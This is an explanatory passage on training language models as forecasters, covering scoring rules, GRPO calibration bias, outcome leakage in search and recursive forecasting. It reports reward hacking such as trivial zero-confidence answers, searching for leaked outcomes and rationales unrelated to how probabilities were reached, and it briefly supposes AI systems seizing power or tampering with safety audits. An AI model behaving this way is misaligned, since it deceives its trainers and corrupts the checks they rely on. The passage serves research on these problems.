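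### Adding a Brier term to a reward for correctness

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics and factual questions gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the reward gives no incentive to learn how sure to be. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had a model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward for correctness.

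When the reward combines a correctness term with a Brier term, a model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. It has no incentive to choose answers that are certain to be wrong and honestly give them 0% confidence. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model reports c, the expected reward is c from the correctness term minus c(1 − c) from the Brier term, or c², which increases with c.

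The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so an error of 0 is perfect.

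| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and removed nearly all the calibration error on the training task. The model was already badly overconfident before training, so the correctness reward did not cause the overconfidence on HotpotQA. It improved the answers but left the stated confidence close to 100%, and a model that is 100% confident and 63% accurate has a calibration error of 0.37. On the other datasets, the correctness reward hardly changed accuracy, and calibration got worse.

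Both terms are necessary. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score though none were correct. A model could do the same on an open forecasting question, such as who will become prime minister, by naming someone who has no chance. It can't do this on a yes-or-no question, because the question specifies the event whose probability it must give.

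### Dividing by the spread of the group

A trainer can use a proper score and still get an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts the score. The original form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division can push a model towards extreme probabilities.

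Suppose the reward is the negative squared error, the true chance of an event is 70%, and the model answers 70% once and 90% once. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so subtracting their mean gives the 90% answer +0.04. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and the 90% answer gets −0.16. On average, the 90% answer gets 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training correctly makes the model less likely to give it.

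Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.04 when the event happens and 0.16 when it doesn't, gives the 90% answer +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Its average is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training makes the overconfident answer more likely. Before the division, the penalty for being confidently wrong was much larger than the gain for being confidently right, which favored the honest answer. The division makes the two equal in size.

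Bereket and Leskovec tested how GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards affects calibration, using a reward based on the log score. In a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true chance, standard GRPO learned to answer 99% whenever the true chance was above 50% and 1% whenever it was below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then used results from real experiments to train the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Two other common algorithms, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated models.

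The researchers did not train a model on the Brier score, but their calculations show the same bias there. The bias is small while the model's forecasts are spread evenly and grows as they gather on one side of 50%, so overconfidence feeds on itself. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that training with the division aims at in large groups. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is each outcome's true chance divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. In a large group split evenly between 70% and 90%, this gives:

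(0.7 / 0.04) / (0.7 / 0.04 + 0.3 / 0.16) ≈ 0.90

The division moves the target from 70% to 90%. Ye and colleagues find that on questions with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

A developer who tracks only accuracy will miss the problem. In the gene experiment, accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it. Ye and colleagues also found that the division made probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right. Leaving out the division fixes this. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* did so, and its GRPO-trained model had a calibration error of 0.054 on the Polymarket questions, close to the market's 0.043.

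### Brier score or log score

Both scores are strictly proper, but the log score can penalize a confident mistake far more heavily. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the log score has no lower limit. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a log score of −4.6, one who gave it 0.1% gets −6.9, and one who gave it 0% gets minus infinity. With the log score, one surprising or wrongly recorded outcome could outweigh everything else in a training batch.

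The log score's lack of a limit causes another problem when a trainer adds a reward for correctness. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 30% confidence earns an average of 0.3 for correctness and −0.61 from the log score, for a total of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues saw this problem in an artificial task where the model could guess the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities, or decline. The model declined almost every time under the log score and got nothing right, whereas under the Brier score it guessed and was right 34.4% of the time.

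There is less evidence that the Brier score trains better on realistic tasks. On HotpotQA, the log score caused no collapse and did only slightly worse than the Brier score, with 59.5% accuracy instead of 62.1% and a calibration error of 0.07 instead of 0.03. Bereket and Leskovec got well-calibrated models from the log score once they removed the division, but they allowed only answers between 1% and 99%, so no penalty could exceed 4.6. Setting a minimum probability is a common way to limit the log score's penalties, though Ye and colleagues note that a log score computed with such a floor is no longer exactly proper.

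The log score's one real advantage is that it is more sensitive to errors on rare events. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 0.1% and the model reports 1%, ten times too high. The expected Brier penalty is 0.00008, about a thirtieth of the penalty for reporting 75% when the true chance is 70%. Under the log score, the two penalties are about the same. Averaged over many questions, the Brier score rewards a model little for getting small probabilities right, and Paleka and colleagues show that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for weakness on questions near 50%. The Brier score is the safer choice for ordinary forecasting questions, but a developer who needs forecasts of rare disasters should check those forecasts separately.

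### When only the winner is rewarded

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best average score they can expect by reporting their honest probabilities, but honesty may not give them the best chance of finishing first. In a contest with a hundred people, honest forecasters with similar information will get similar scores, so the winner will probably be someone who took a risk that succeeded.

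Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament in which a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities played against 30 others on five numerical questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting the forecast on one question, and 17.3% when distorting two. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker with more than about ten questions.

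Asking more questions doesn't help an honest forecaster win if one hidden event affects all the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a long series of coin flips in which every coin has the same chance of landing heads, either two-thirds or one-third, and both cases are equally likely. An honest forecaster reports a 50% chance of heads for every flip and has an expected Brier score of 0.25 in both cases. A gambler who always reports two-thirds has an expected score of 0.22 if the coins favor heads and 0.33 if they favor tails, which averages 0.28. But if a second gambler always reports one-third, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster once there are enough flips, even though the honest forecaster has the best average.

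An election can be the hidden event. In September 2024, a forecaster answering many questions about American policy in 2025 could have improved their odds of coming first by assuming that one candidate would win and answering every question accordingly. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had chosen his answers to maximize his chance of winning.

GRPO with the division and a group of two is a contest of this kind, because the better answer gets +1 and the worse gets −1, whatever the margin. Removing the division makes the size of each reward count, so GRPO is no longer such a contest. A contest can also arise outside the training algorithm, when a developer trains many models and releases the one with the best score on last season's questions. This favors whichever model happened to be overconfident in the right direction, even if none of them was gambling on purpose. Paleka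 and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make such consistent bets. They recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods, starting from different dates, so that no single event decides the result.

### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration is a popular measure of forecasting because it is easy to understand, but a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred is elected. Someone better informed gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the favorites won instead of one in ten. But the informed forecaster gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085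 compared with 0.0099.

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events by choosing probabilities partly at random, using only past forecasts and outcomes. The forecaster doesn't need to understand what causes the events. A trainer who rewarded calibration alone could therefore get a model that has learned only to correct its own past averages.

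Proper scores also reward gathering evidence. Suppose the available news supports a 90% chance on half of a set of questions and a 30% chance on the other half. A model that reads none of it and answers 60% every time is calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. A model that reads the news and reports honestly is also calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.15. Ye and colleagues call this difference the information gap. They distinguish it from the reporting gap, which is the penalty for stating a probability that doesn't fit the evidence the model has found. Their training reward covers both gaps because their model searches for its own evidence before it answers.

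### The rationale goes ungraded

A proper score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so a model can't raise its score with a persuasive rationale, but it also gets no extra reward for an honest and careful one. Training reinforces the reasoning along with the probability, so when a forecast is right by luck, the bad reasoning behind it also becomes more likely. Over many questions, training should favor reasoning that leads to better probabilities, but it doesn't consistently encourage or discourage parts of the rationale that don't affect the probability. A model could therefore work out its probability in one way and learn to justify it in another.

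Damani and colleagues saw a mild form of this. When they trained a model on mathematics with the Brier term, its calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.10, but its written analyses of its own uncertainty stayed generic and often had no connection to particular steps of the solution. The analyses did help somewhat on HotpotQA, where preventing the trained model from writing them raised its calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09, though most of the improvement from training remained.

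Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a model can give coherent reasoning that isn't what produced its conclusion. They add that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome yet. A good record of Brier scores is therefore a much stronger reason to trust a model's probabilities than to trust its explanations. This matters most to people who make decisions based on a forecast, since they often need to know what would change the forecast.

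### Honest about the recorded outcome

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting the probability that the trainer will record a yes, which can differ from the probability of the event if the records contain errors. Suppose a resolver records 5% of yes outcomes as no and 5% of no outcomes as yes. An event with a true chance of 99% will then be recorded as a yes only 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 94% of the time, and a model trained on the Brier score will learn to answer 94%. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. Such errors limit how well a model can learn to give very high or very low probabilities.

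If a trainer fills in the outcome early, the Brier score rewards the model for predicting the trainer's guess instead of the event, as with the simulated votes on Svyrydenko. Every proper score is calculated from the outcome, so for a question about the next five years, the trainer has no actual outcome to enter until the five years are over.

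## Waiting for outcomes and training on events that have already happened

A trainer can grade forecasts against real outcomes by waiting for the events to happen, or by asking about events that have already happened since the model's knowledge cutoff. Waiting works well for questions about tomorrow but badly for questions about next year. Using past events lets the trainer grade forecasts immediately, but it only works over horizons of months, and only if the trainer can keep the answers away from the model.

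### Storing forecasts until their outcomes arrive

The most direct way to train on delayed outcomes is to store each forecast, score it when the question resolves, and then update the model. Han and colleagues run this cycle every day. At 20:00 their system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it answers. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, drops any questions whose outcomes it can't find, and trains the model on the rest. Nobody knows the outcomes when the model answers, so they can't leak. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

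A one-day wait does little harm because the model stays the same in the meantime. Over a year-long wait, the developer will probably replace the model before the grade arrives. The developer can still use the grade to train the successor, but the successor then learns from another model's answers. This works poorly because reinforcement learning changes how often a model writes things it already tends to write. In the recipe from Thinking Machines, Qwen3.8-27B writes about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) per forecast. If a successor is on average 2% less likely than the old model to write each token, its chance of writing the whole answer is 0.98^600 times the old model's chance, or about five millionths of it. Penalizing that answer teaches the successor almost nothing about its own mistakes. Training algorithms can correct for small differences between an older and a newer version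 of a model, but they limit the correction, to 20% per token in the GRPO runs in *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

Waiting for outcomes also makes each update take as long as the forecast horizon. The Thinking Machines recipe uses 128 updates. If each one had to wait for the outcomes of the current model's forecasts, training would take about four months with next-day questions and 32 years with three-month questions. Asking new questions every day doesn't remove the delay. After the first year, grades on one-year forecasts would arrive daily, but each would be for a forecast the model made a year earlier, and the current model may no longer have the same habits.

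The question and its outcome stay useful for longer than the old model's answer. A trainer can ask the successor the same question and grade its new answer, provided the successor doesn't already know what happened. It often will know, because developers usually train new models on newer text. The trainer can also avoid waiting by asking a current model about events that happened too recently for it to have read about them.

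### How training on past events works

Take the question of who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A trainer could use it as follows:

1. Choose a model with a known knowledge cutoff. The weights of Qwen3, a family of open models, came out in April 2025, so their training text cannot contain a vote held in July.
2. Write the question from later news. A language model reads an article about the vote and writes a question that someone could have asked beforehand, with resolution criteria and the answer.
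3. Freeze the evidence at a date before resolution. If the date is 17 June, the model may see only articles published by then.
4. Have the model answer several times, each time with its reasoning and a probability.
5. Score each answer against the recorded outcome, for example with the Brier score.
6. Update the model and go on to the next batch of questions.

With past events, the trainer has every outcome from the start, so the model can learn from its own current answers and work through thousands of questions in days.

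Most of the work is in writing and filtering the questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the OpenForecaster project made a training set from 248,321 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions per article, about 745,000 in all. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle the question, then kept only the best question from each article. It also rewrote questions that gave away the answer. After the researchers removed questions that had numerical answers or were about events before 2024, they had 52,183 left, 7% of the original set.

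Turtel and colleagues use two language models, a predictor and a resolver. The predictor is the model in training, and it is given only news from before the forecast date. The resolver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later news and records whether the event happened. The resolver can still make mistakes, but they don't depend on how persuasive a forecast was, because it never receives the predictor's answers.

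Training on outcomes almost completely removes the reliance on plausibility for the stated probability, but additions to the reward can bring some of it back. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that some models produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. The researchers deducted reward for this, and their scoring program could also add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. The bonus doesn't depend on the outcome, so it introduces a small reward for approval into training that otherwise rewards accuracy.

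### What the main training runs achieved

The earlier runs gave the model a fixed set of articles or headlines with each question. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones, using the Brier score as the reward. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the model's score improved from 0.215 to 0.190, but the second figure combines seven forecasts per question. Turtel and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news, using the log score as the reward. Its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on the 293 Metaculus questions and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 generated questions.

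Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on its roughly 10,000 questions, which had the form "Will this event occur before this date?", again with the Brier score as the reward. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports the result on Metaculus's baseline score, which is a rescaled log score. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, then:

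Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

Always forecasting 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, which means the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from 65% to 69%. Before training, Mantic's research agents had gathered information on each question and put it in the prompt. Without this research and Mantic's tools for building a probability distribution, training raised a model's score by only about 3 points instead of 7.

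Chandak and colleagues ask open questions, so their model has to supply a name or place as well as a probability. Their version of the Brier score gives 0 to an answer with no confidence, and higher is better, so the usual baseline of 0.25 doesn't apply. When they rewarded this score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Adding a reward for correct answers cut that share to about 4%, because a correct guess now earned much more even at low confidence. Their final model has only 8 billion parameters, but it got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, the model Mantic started from, on 302 questions from May to August 2025.

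Two 2026 projects train the model to find its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let Qwen3.5-35B-A3B run up to three web searches per question and read pages and financial data, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. The model trained once on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with forecasts dated 7 to 90 days before resolution. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it went from submitting a forecast 79% of the time to almost every time.

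In the other project, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, which they turned into 3,965 forecasting tasks by asking about most events on several dates. Many events have more than two possible outcomes, so the researchers score each forecast by adding up its squared errors over all outcomes. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, and giving every outcome equal probability scores 0.771 on their main test set. The untrained model did only slightly better, at 0.731, and training improved its score to 0.626. The 95% confidence intervals of the model's two scores don't overlap.

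Ye and colleagues also measured where the improvement came from. They had several models forecast from the articles that the model had found before training and from those it found after training. The articles found after training improved Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. So most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. More than half of that advantage remained when neither model had any articles, which suggests that the trained model had partly learned how often events of this kind happen.

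### Comparing the scores with simple forecasts

Three of the runs report ordinary Brier scores, on which a constant 50% earns 0.25:

| | Trained model | Larger model | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Metaculus questions | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | – |
| Afifi and colleagues | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

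Afifi and colleagues present their model as ahead of every leading model they tested, but it scored slightly worse than it would have by forecasting 50% on every question. Whenever a model declined to answer, they entered 0.25, the score a 50% forecast gets, so a model that declined every question would have finished first. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded those where the market gave one outcome a probability above 90%, and the models couldn't see the market price. But the market's score shows that the questions were predictable to some degree.

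The lead of 0.002 over Claude Opus 4.5 is also small enough to be due to chance. Suppose the two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points on questions where the probability is near 50%. The difference between their Brier scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.10 per question, which gives a standard error of about 0.006 over 265 questions. It would take about 10,000 independent questions for a lead of 0.002 to reach two standard errors.

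Other leads over large models are fragile too. Mantic calls its lead marginal. The significant win over o1 in *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* came from the version that combined seven forecasts. Ye and colleagues' model effectively tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scoring 0.626 against 0.624. There is much stronger evidence that training improves the original model, often by enough for a small model to match a far larger one.

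A score well below 0.25 can be unimpressive if most questions resolve the same way. In the Metaculus tournament before the one that Mantic used as a test, 18.8% of comparable questions resolved yes. Always answering 18.8% on a set with that share would score 0.188 × 0.812 ≈ 0.153, without any knowledge of the individual questions. The recipe from Thinking Machines includes this kind of baseline. Always answering with the training set's share of yes outcomes scores 0.229 on the recipe's 256 test questions. Qwen3.8-27B did better than that even before training and reached 0.171 afterward, so its forecasts reflected more than the overall share of yes outcomes.

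### When the answer is already in the evidence

All these results depend on the model not having had access to the outcome. Leaked outcomes in a test set make a model look better than it is, and in a training set they make it worse, because training then rewards the model for finding the outcome instead of predicting it.

Search engines are the most obvious source of leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked the filters meant to return only pages from before a given date. For 71% of questions, Google's filter returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model gpt-oss-120b got a Brier score of 0.10 when it forecast from pages with leaks and 0.24 when it forecast from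 pages without them. The second score is barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, but a trainer who saw only the first would think the model was an excellent forecaster.

Suppose a model in training searches for the leaked outcome of each question, reports it with certainty when it finds it, and otherwise answers 50%. If it finds the outcome for 41% of questions, its average Brier score is 0.59 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15. This is better than the 0.24 that gpt-oss-120b got by forecasting from clean pages, so training would favor searching for leaked outcomes. On a question about the real future, where there is no outcome to find, the same model would answer 50%.

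Chandak and colleagues saw this kind of damage. More than 40% of the questions their second model selected contained the answer. Training Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting, but training helped after they edited the leaks out. With all the filters applied, 10,000 questions gave better results than the 30,000 edited ones. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the work, attributes the decline in forecasting to shortcuts in the unfiltered questions.

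Removing the answer from the text doesn't remove every clue. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a trainer in 2025 uses only questions that have resolved, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A forecaster could work out at least 3.8% of the answers in one published dataset by this kind of reasoning, and at least 10% in another. Trainers can prevent this by keeping only questions that would have resolved by now whatever the answer. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* applied a rule like this to its test questions.

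Questions written from news have a related problem, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. A question about who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July presupposes that somebody will be. Paleka and colleagues found that some generated questions were so specific that nobody would have asked them in advance, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

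The ranking of search results can also leak information about later events, even when every page has the right date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Chandak and colleagues avoid wrong dates by using fixed monthly archives of news, and they only use articles from at least a month before each question resolves. But they rank the articles with a recent Qwen3 model, so the ranking may still reflect later events.

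A model's stated knowledge cutoff can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o, whose reported cutoff is October 2023, that its cutoff was November. It then gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between Biden and Xi, although it could have guessed this from earlier reports. Chandak and colleagues say that Qwen3 has no official cutoff and that the models give inconsistent answers when asked, most often October 2023 or June 2024. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on forecasts dated from July 2024 and tested it on forecasts dated from February 2025, two months before the model's release. Its original training data may therefore have covered some of the events. Its score of 0.247 before training on forecasts suggests that it couldn't recall many outcomes without help, but that training might have taught it to use information it already contained. It is safer to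 use only events from after the model's release, as Ye and colleagues did with GLM-4.5-Air.

Training questions can also reveal the outcomes of test questions. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but questions and research from later in 2025 could have taught it what happened that year. Part of the rise from 38.6 to 45.8 may come from this overlap. Thinking Machines' own recipe uses a stricter split, in which every training event closed before 20 October 2025 and every test event first appeared on or after that date.

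Strict filters can also remove information that a forecaster could have used. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove results and lines with dates after the forecast date, and have another language model check each result for hints of the outcome. One question, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Claude Opus 4.5 got no results from two of its three searches, and the filter rejected a Wikipedia page because it mentioned 18 June. A person forecasting on 11 June could have read that page as it stood that day. During training, the Qwen model reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. Afifi and colleagues interpret this drop as discipline, but the model may have learned that searches often return nothing. If so, it would search too little on live questions, where nothing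 needs filtering.

The most reliable check for leakage is to ask the finished model about events that haven't happened yet, as Han and colleagues do every evening, and compare its scores with those on past events of similar difficulty. If the model does much worse on the future events, leakage is a likely reason.

### The longest horizon that past events allow

Past events can only train forecasts up to a certain horizon. The forecast date can't be earlier than the knowledge cutoff, because the model would then know things that happened after the date on which it is supposed to be answering. The resolution can't be later than the day of training, because the trainer would have no outcome. Therefore:

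Longest horizon = trainer's date − knowledge cutoff

Questions from August 2024 to December 2025 can have a horizon of about 16 months at most. A 12-month question fits only if its forecast date falls in the first four months, and a 15-month question only if it falls in the first month. Short questions fit almost anywhere in the period, so they will make up most of the training set unless the trainer selects for long ones. In practice, Turtel and colleagues used horizons of days to several weeks, and Afifi and colleagues went up to 90 days.

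The limit is tighter for the newest models. In October 2026, a developer training a model with a January 2026 cutoff has about nine months of events to train on. Paleka and colleagues note that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, which leaves even less time when a model is new. Keeping the same model for another year adds a year to the limit, but also leaves the model another year out of date. To train on five-year questions in October 2026, a developer would need a model that knows nothing after October 2021, either an old model or one trained only on old text.

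Splitting the data by date removes a larger share of long questions than of short ones. The Thinking Machines recipe leaves out events that were open on the day that separates training from testing, so that no outcome from the testing period enters the training data. This removed only 49 of 869 events, but a year-long event is far more likely to be open on that day than a weekend-long one.

Training can also shorten the horizon by teaching the model about the period it is asked to forecast. Suppose a model has trained on questions that resolved by the end of June 2025, and then gets a question with a forecast date in January and a resolution in July. The nominal horizon is six months, but the model may have learned enough from the earlier outcomes to know roughly how the first five months went. Paleka and colleagues conclude that sorting the questions by date teaches a model to predict only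 over short horizons. Shuffling them is no better in principle, because the model can then learn who won the primaries from the outcome of the election.

How much a model learns this way seems to depend on the setup. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* showed its model each question only once, because repetition led to severe overfitting, and says the model in effect "learns the future". Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between sorted and shuffled questions. In the Thinking Machines recipe, the second pass through the questions improved the test score by only 0.003. These comparisons use overall scores, so they don't show whether the longest forecasts suffer most.

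Training on forecasts from earlier dates helps, but those dates can't precede the model's knowledge cutoff. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event, rather than one, improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed, but by only 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days. The method gets more training out of each outcome, and more of that training is on long-range forecasts.

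### Why thousands of questions can count as a hundred

A large training set from one period contains less evidence than its size suggests, because the same developments affect many of its outcomes. This is clearest when several questions are about the same event. The 5,232 questions in the data behind the Thinking Machines recipe come from only 869 events, and a few events supply more than a hundred questions each. Ye and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole events instead of single forecasts.

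Questions about different events can also share a cause. Paleka and colleagues point out that the COVID-19 pandemic affected almost every question of real-world importance. Mantic's training period includes the November 2024 US presidential election, so a model could earn extra reward on many later questions just by leaning towards the eventual winner.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n results have the same variance and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent results:

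Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 questions and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is 10,000 / 100.99 ≈ 99. With 1,000 questions it is 91, so the other 9,000 raise it by only about 8. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here, however many questions the trainer writes. By the earlier calculation, 100 is just enough to tell a forecast of 70% from one of 90%, but far too few to tell 70% from 75%. Real questions don't all have the same correlation, and many pairs have almost none, so this example is not an estimate for any of the training sets above.

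Testing a model on the months right after its training period may not reveal what it wrongly learned from that period. Turtel and colleagues train on forecasts up to 30 January 2025 and test on forecasts starting on 1 February. Ye and colleagues train on forecasts up to the end of February 2026 and test on March to May. These tests show that the improvement carries over to new events a few weeks or months later, when much of the political and economic situation is still the same. A habit that helps only in that situation, such as expecting a particular government to get its way, would improve the test results just as real skill would.

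Correlation is a bigger problem at long horizons. Sixteen months contain about sixteen separate one-month periods but only one full year. Two one-year forecasts that start in August and December 2024 share eight months of history, including any surprises. A trainer can write thousands more questions about that year, but they would all test the model on the same events. To get evidence from a second, separate year, the trainer has to either wait another year or use a model with an earlier knowledge cutoff.

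## Grading against a later forecast or a market price

When a question won't resolve for years, a trainer can instead grade the forecast against a better-informed one, such as the model's own forecast a month later or the price on a betting market. A well-written rationale doesn't raise either score, but the scores can teach the model about the outcome only if the later forecast or market price is itself tied to the outcome.

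### Why an honest forecast predicts its own revision

A forecaster who expects to say 60% next month should already say 60% today. Suppose that in August a forecaster gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning a November election, and expects new polls to move the forecast to either 60% or 50% by September, with equal probability. Those two forecasts average 55%, which matches the August forecast. In general, an honest probability is the average of the probabilities the forecaster would give after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is.

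The September forecast can therefore replace the outcome in the Brier score. If p is the August report and f is the September forecast, the expected penalty is:

E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + Var(f)

The variance of f doesn't depend on p, so the best report is the expected September forecast, 55%. Grading against the September forecast works only if the September forecaster reports honestly.

A later forecast has the advantage of being much less noisy than an outcome. In this example, the September forecast is 5 points away from 55%, while the outcome is 45 or 55 points away. Showing by two standard errors that 55% is a better report than 60% would take about 1,600 independent outcomes, but only 16 September forecasts.

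Learning from successive predictions is called temporal-difference learning, and Richard Sutton set out the method in 1988. Arun gives its update rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) is the September forecast. The immediate reward r is 0 because nothing has resolved yet, and the discount rate γ is 1 because a later result counts in full. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If the forecast rises from 0.55 to 0.60 and α is 0.1, the rule raises the August forecast to 0.555.

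### A chain of forecasts from August to November

Recursive forecasting applies this idea to Requiem, the fictional model that forecasts well only when its reward comes soon. For an election on 7 November, it works as follows:

1. On 7 August, the trainer asks the model what it will predict on 7 September about its own 7 October forecast.
2. On 7 September, the trainer asks what the model will forecast on 7 October, and uses the answer to reward the August forecast.
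3. On 7 October, the trainer asks who will win, and uses the answer to reward the September forecast.
4. On 7 November, the trainer uses the election result to reward the October forecast.

Suppose the model gives a candidate 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the candidate wins. If the reward is the negative squared error, the trainer gives these rewards:

| Forecast date | Forecast | Target | Reward | Reward against the election result |
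|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.0025 | −0.2025 |
| 7 September | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| 7 October | 0.70 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Each reward arrives within a month. In October, the model does best by forecasting honestly, because the trainer compares that forecast with the result. In September, it therefore does best by predicting an honest October forecast, and the same reasoning applies to August. If the model could foresee a mistake in its October forecast, it would also have a reason to avoid that mistake in October.

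Ordinary temporal-difference learning is meant to make a model better at predicting. Arun mainly wants to get honest answers from a model that can already predict well, so the developers would explain to the model how it is rewarded and why honest forecasting gets the highest reward. He hopes this would work fairly well even before any training.

### Conditions for the chain to work

When each forecast is graded against the next one, the last must be graded against the real outcome. Otherwise, a model could answer 50% every month and get a perfect reward each time. On a five-year question with monthly forecasts, the trainer can give 59 rewards before the outcome arrives, but these measure only whether successive forecasts agree. Questions that resolve sooner have to teach the model that consistent forecasts are fully rewarded only if they are also right.

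The trainer must also still control the reward when the outcome arrives. Arun's extreme example is forecasting whether AI systems will seize power. A model that expects those systems to control later rewards could give the answer they would prefer. He therefore suggests using the method to forecast events that will resolve well before any loss of control, or early warning signs of it.

The model must believe that the trainer will carry out the plan. A model that thinks it is in a test with no later reward might go back to writing forecasts that look good immediately. Developers would therefore need a record of keeping such promises. Rewarding only some of the forecasts might work almost as well, if the model knew that was the arrangement.

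Finally, developers shouldn't train another system to get high forecasts from the forecaster. For example, if they reward a second model whenever the forecaster predicts that it will look safe in an audit, the second model could learn to tamper with the audit. The forecast would then no longer be a reliable guide to safety.

### How errors spread along the chain

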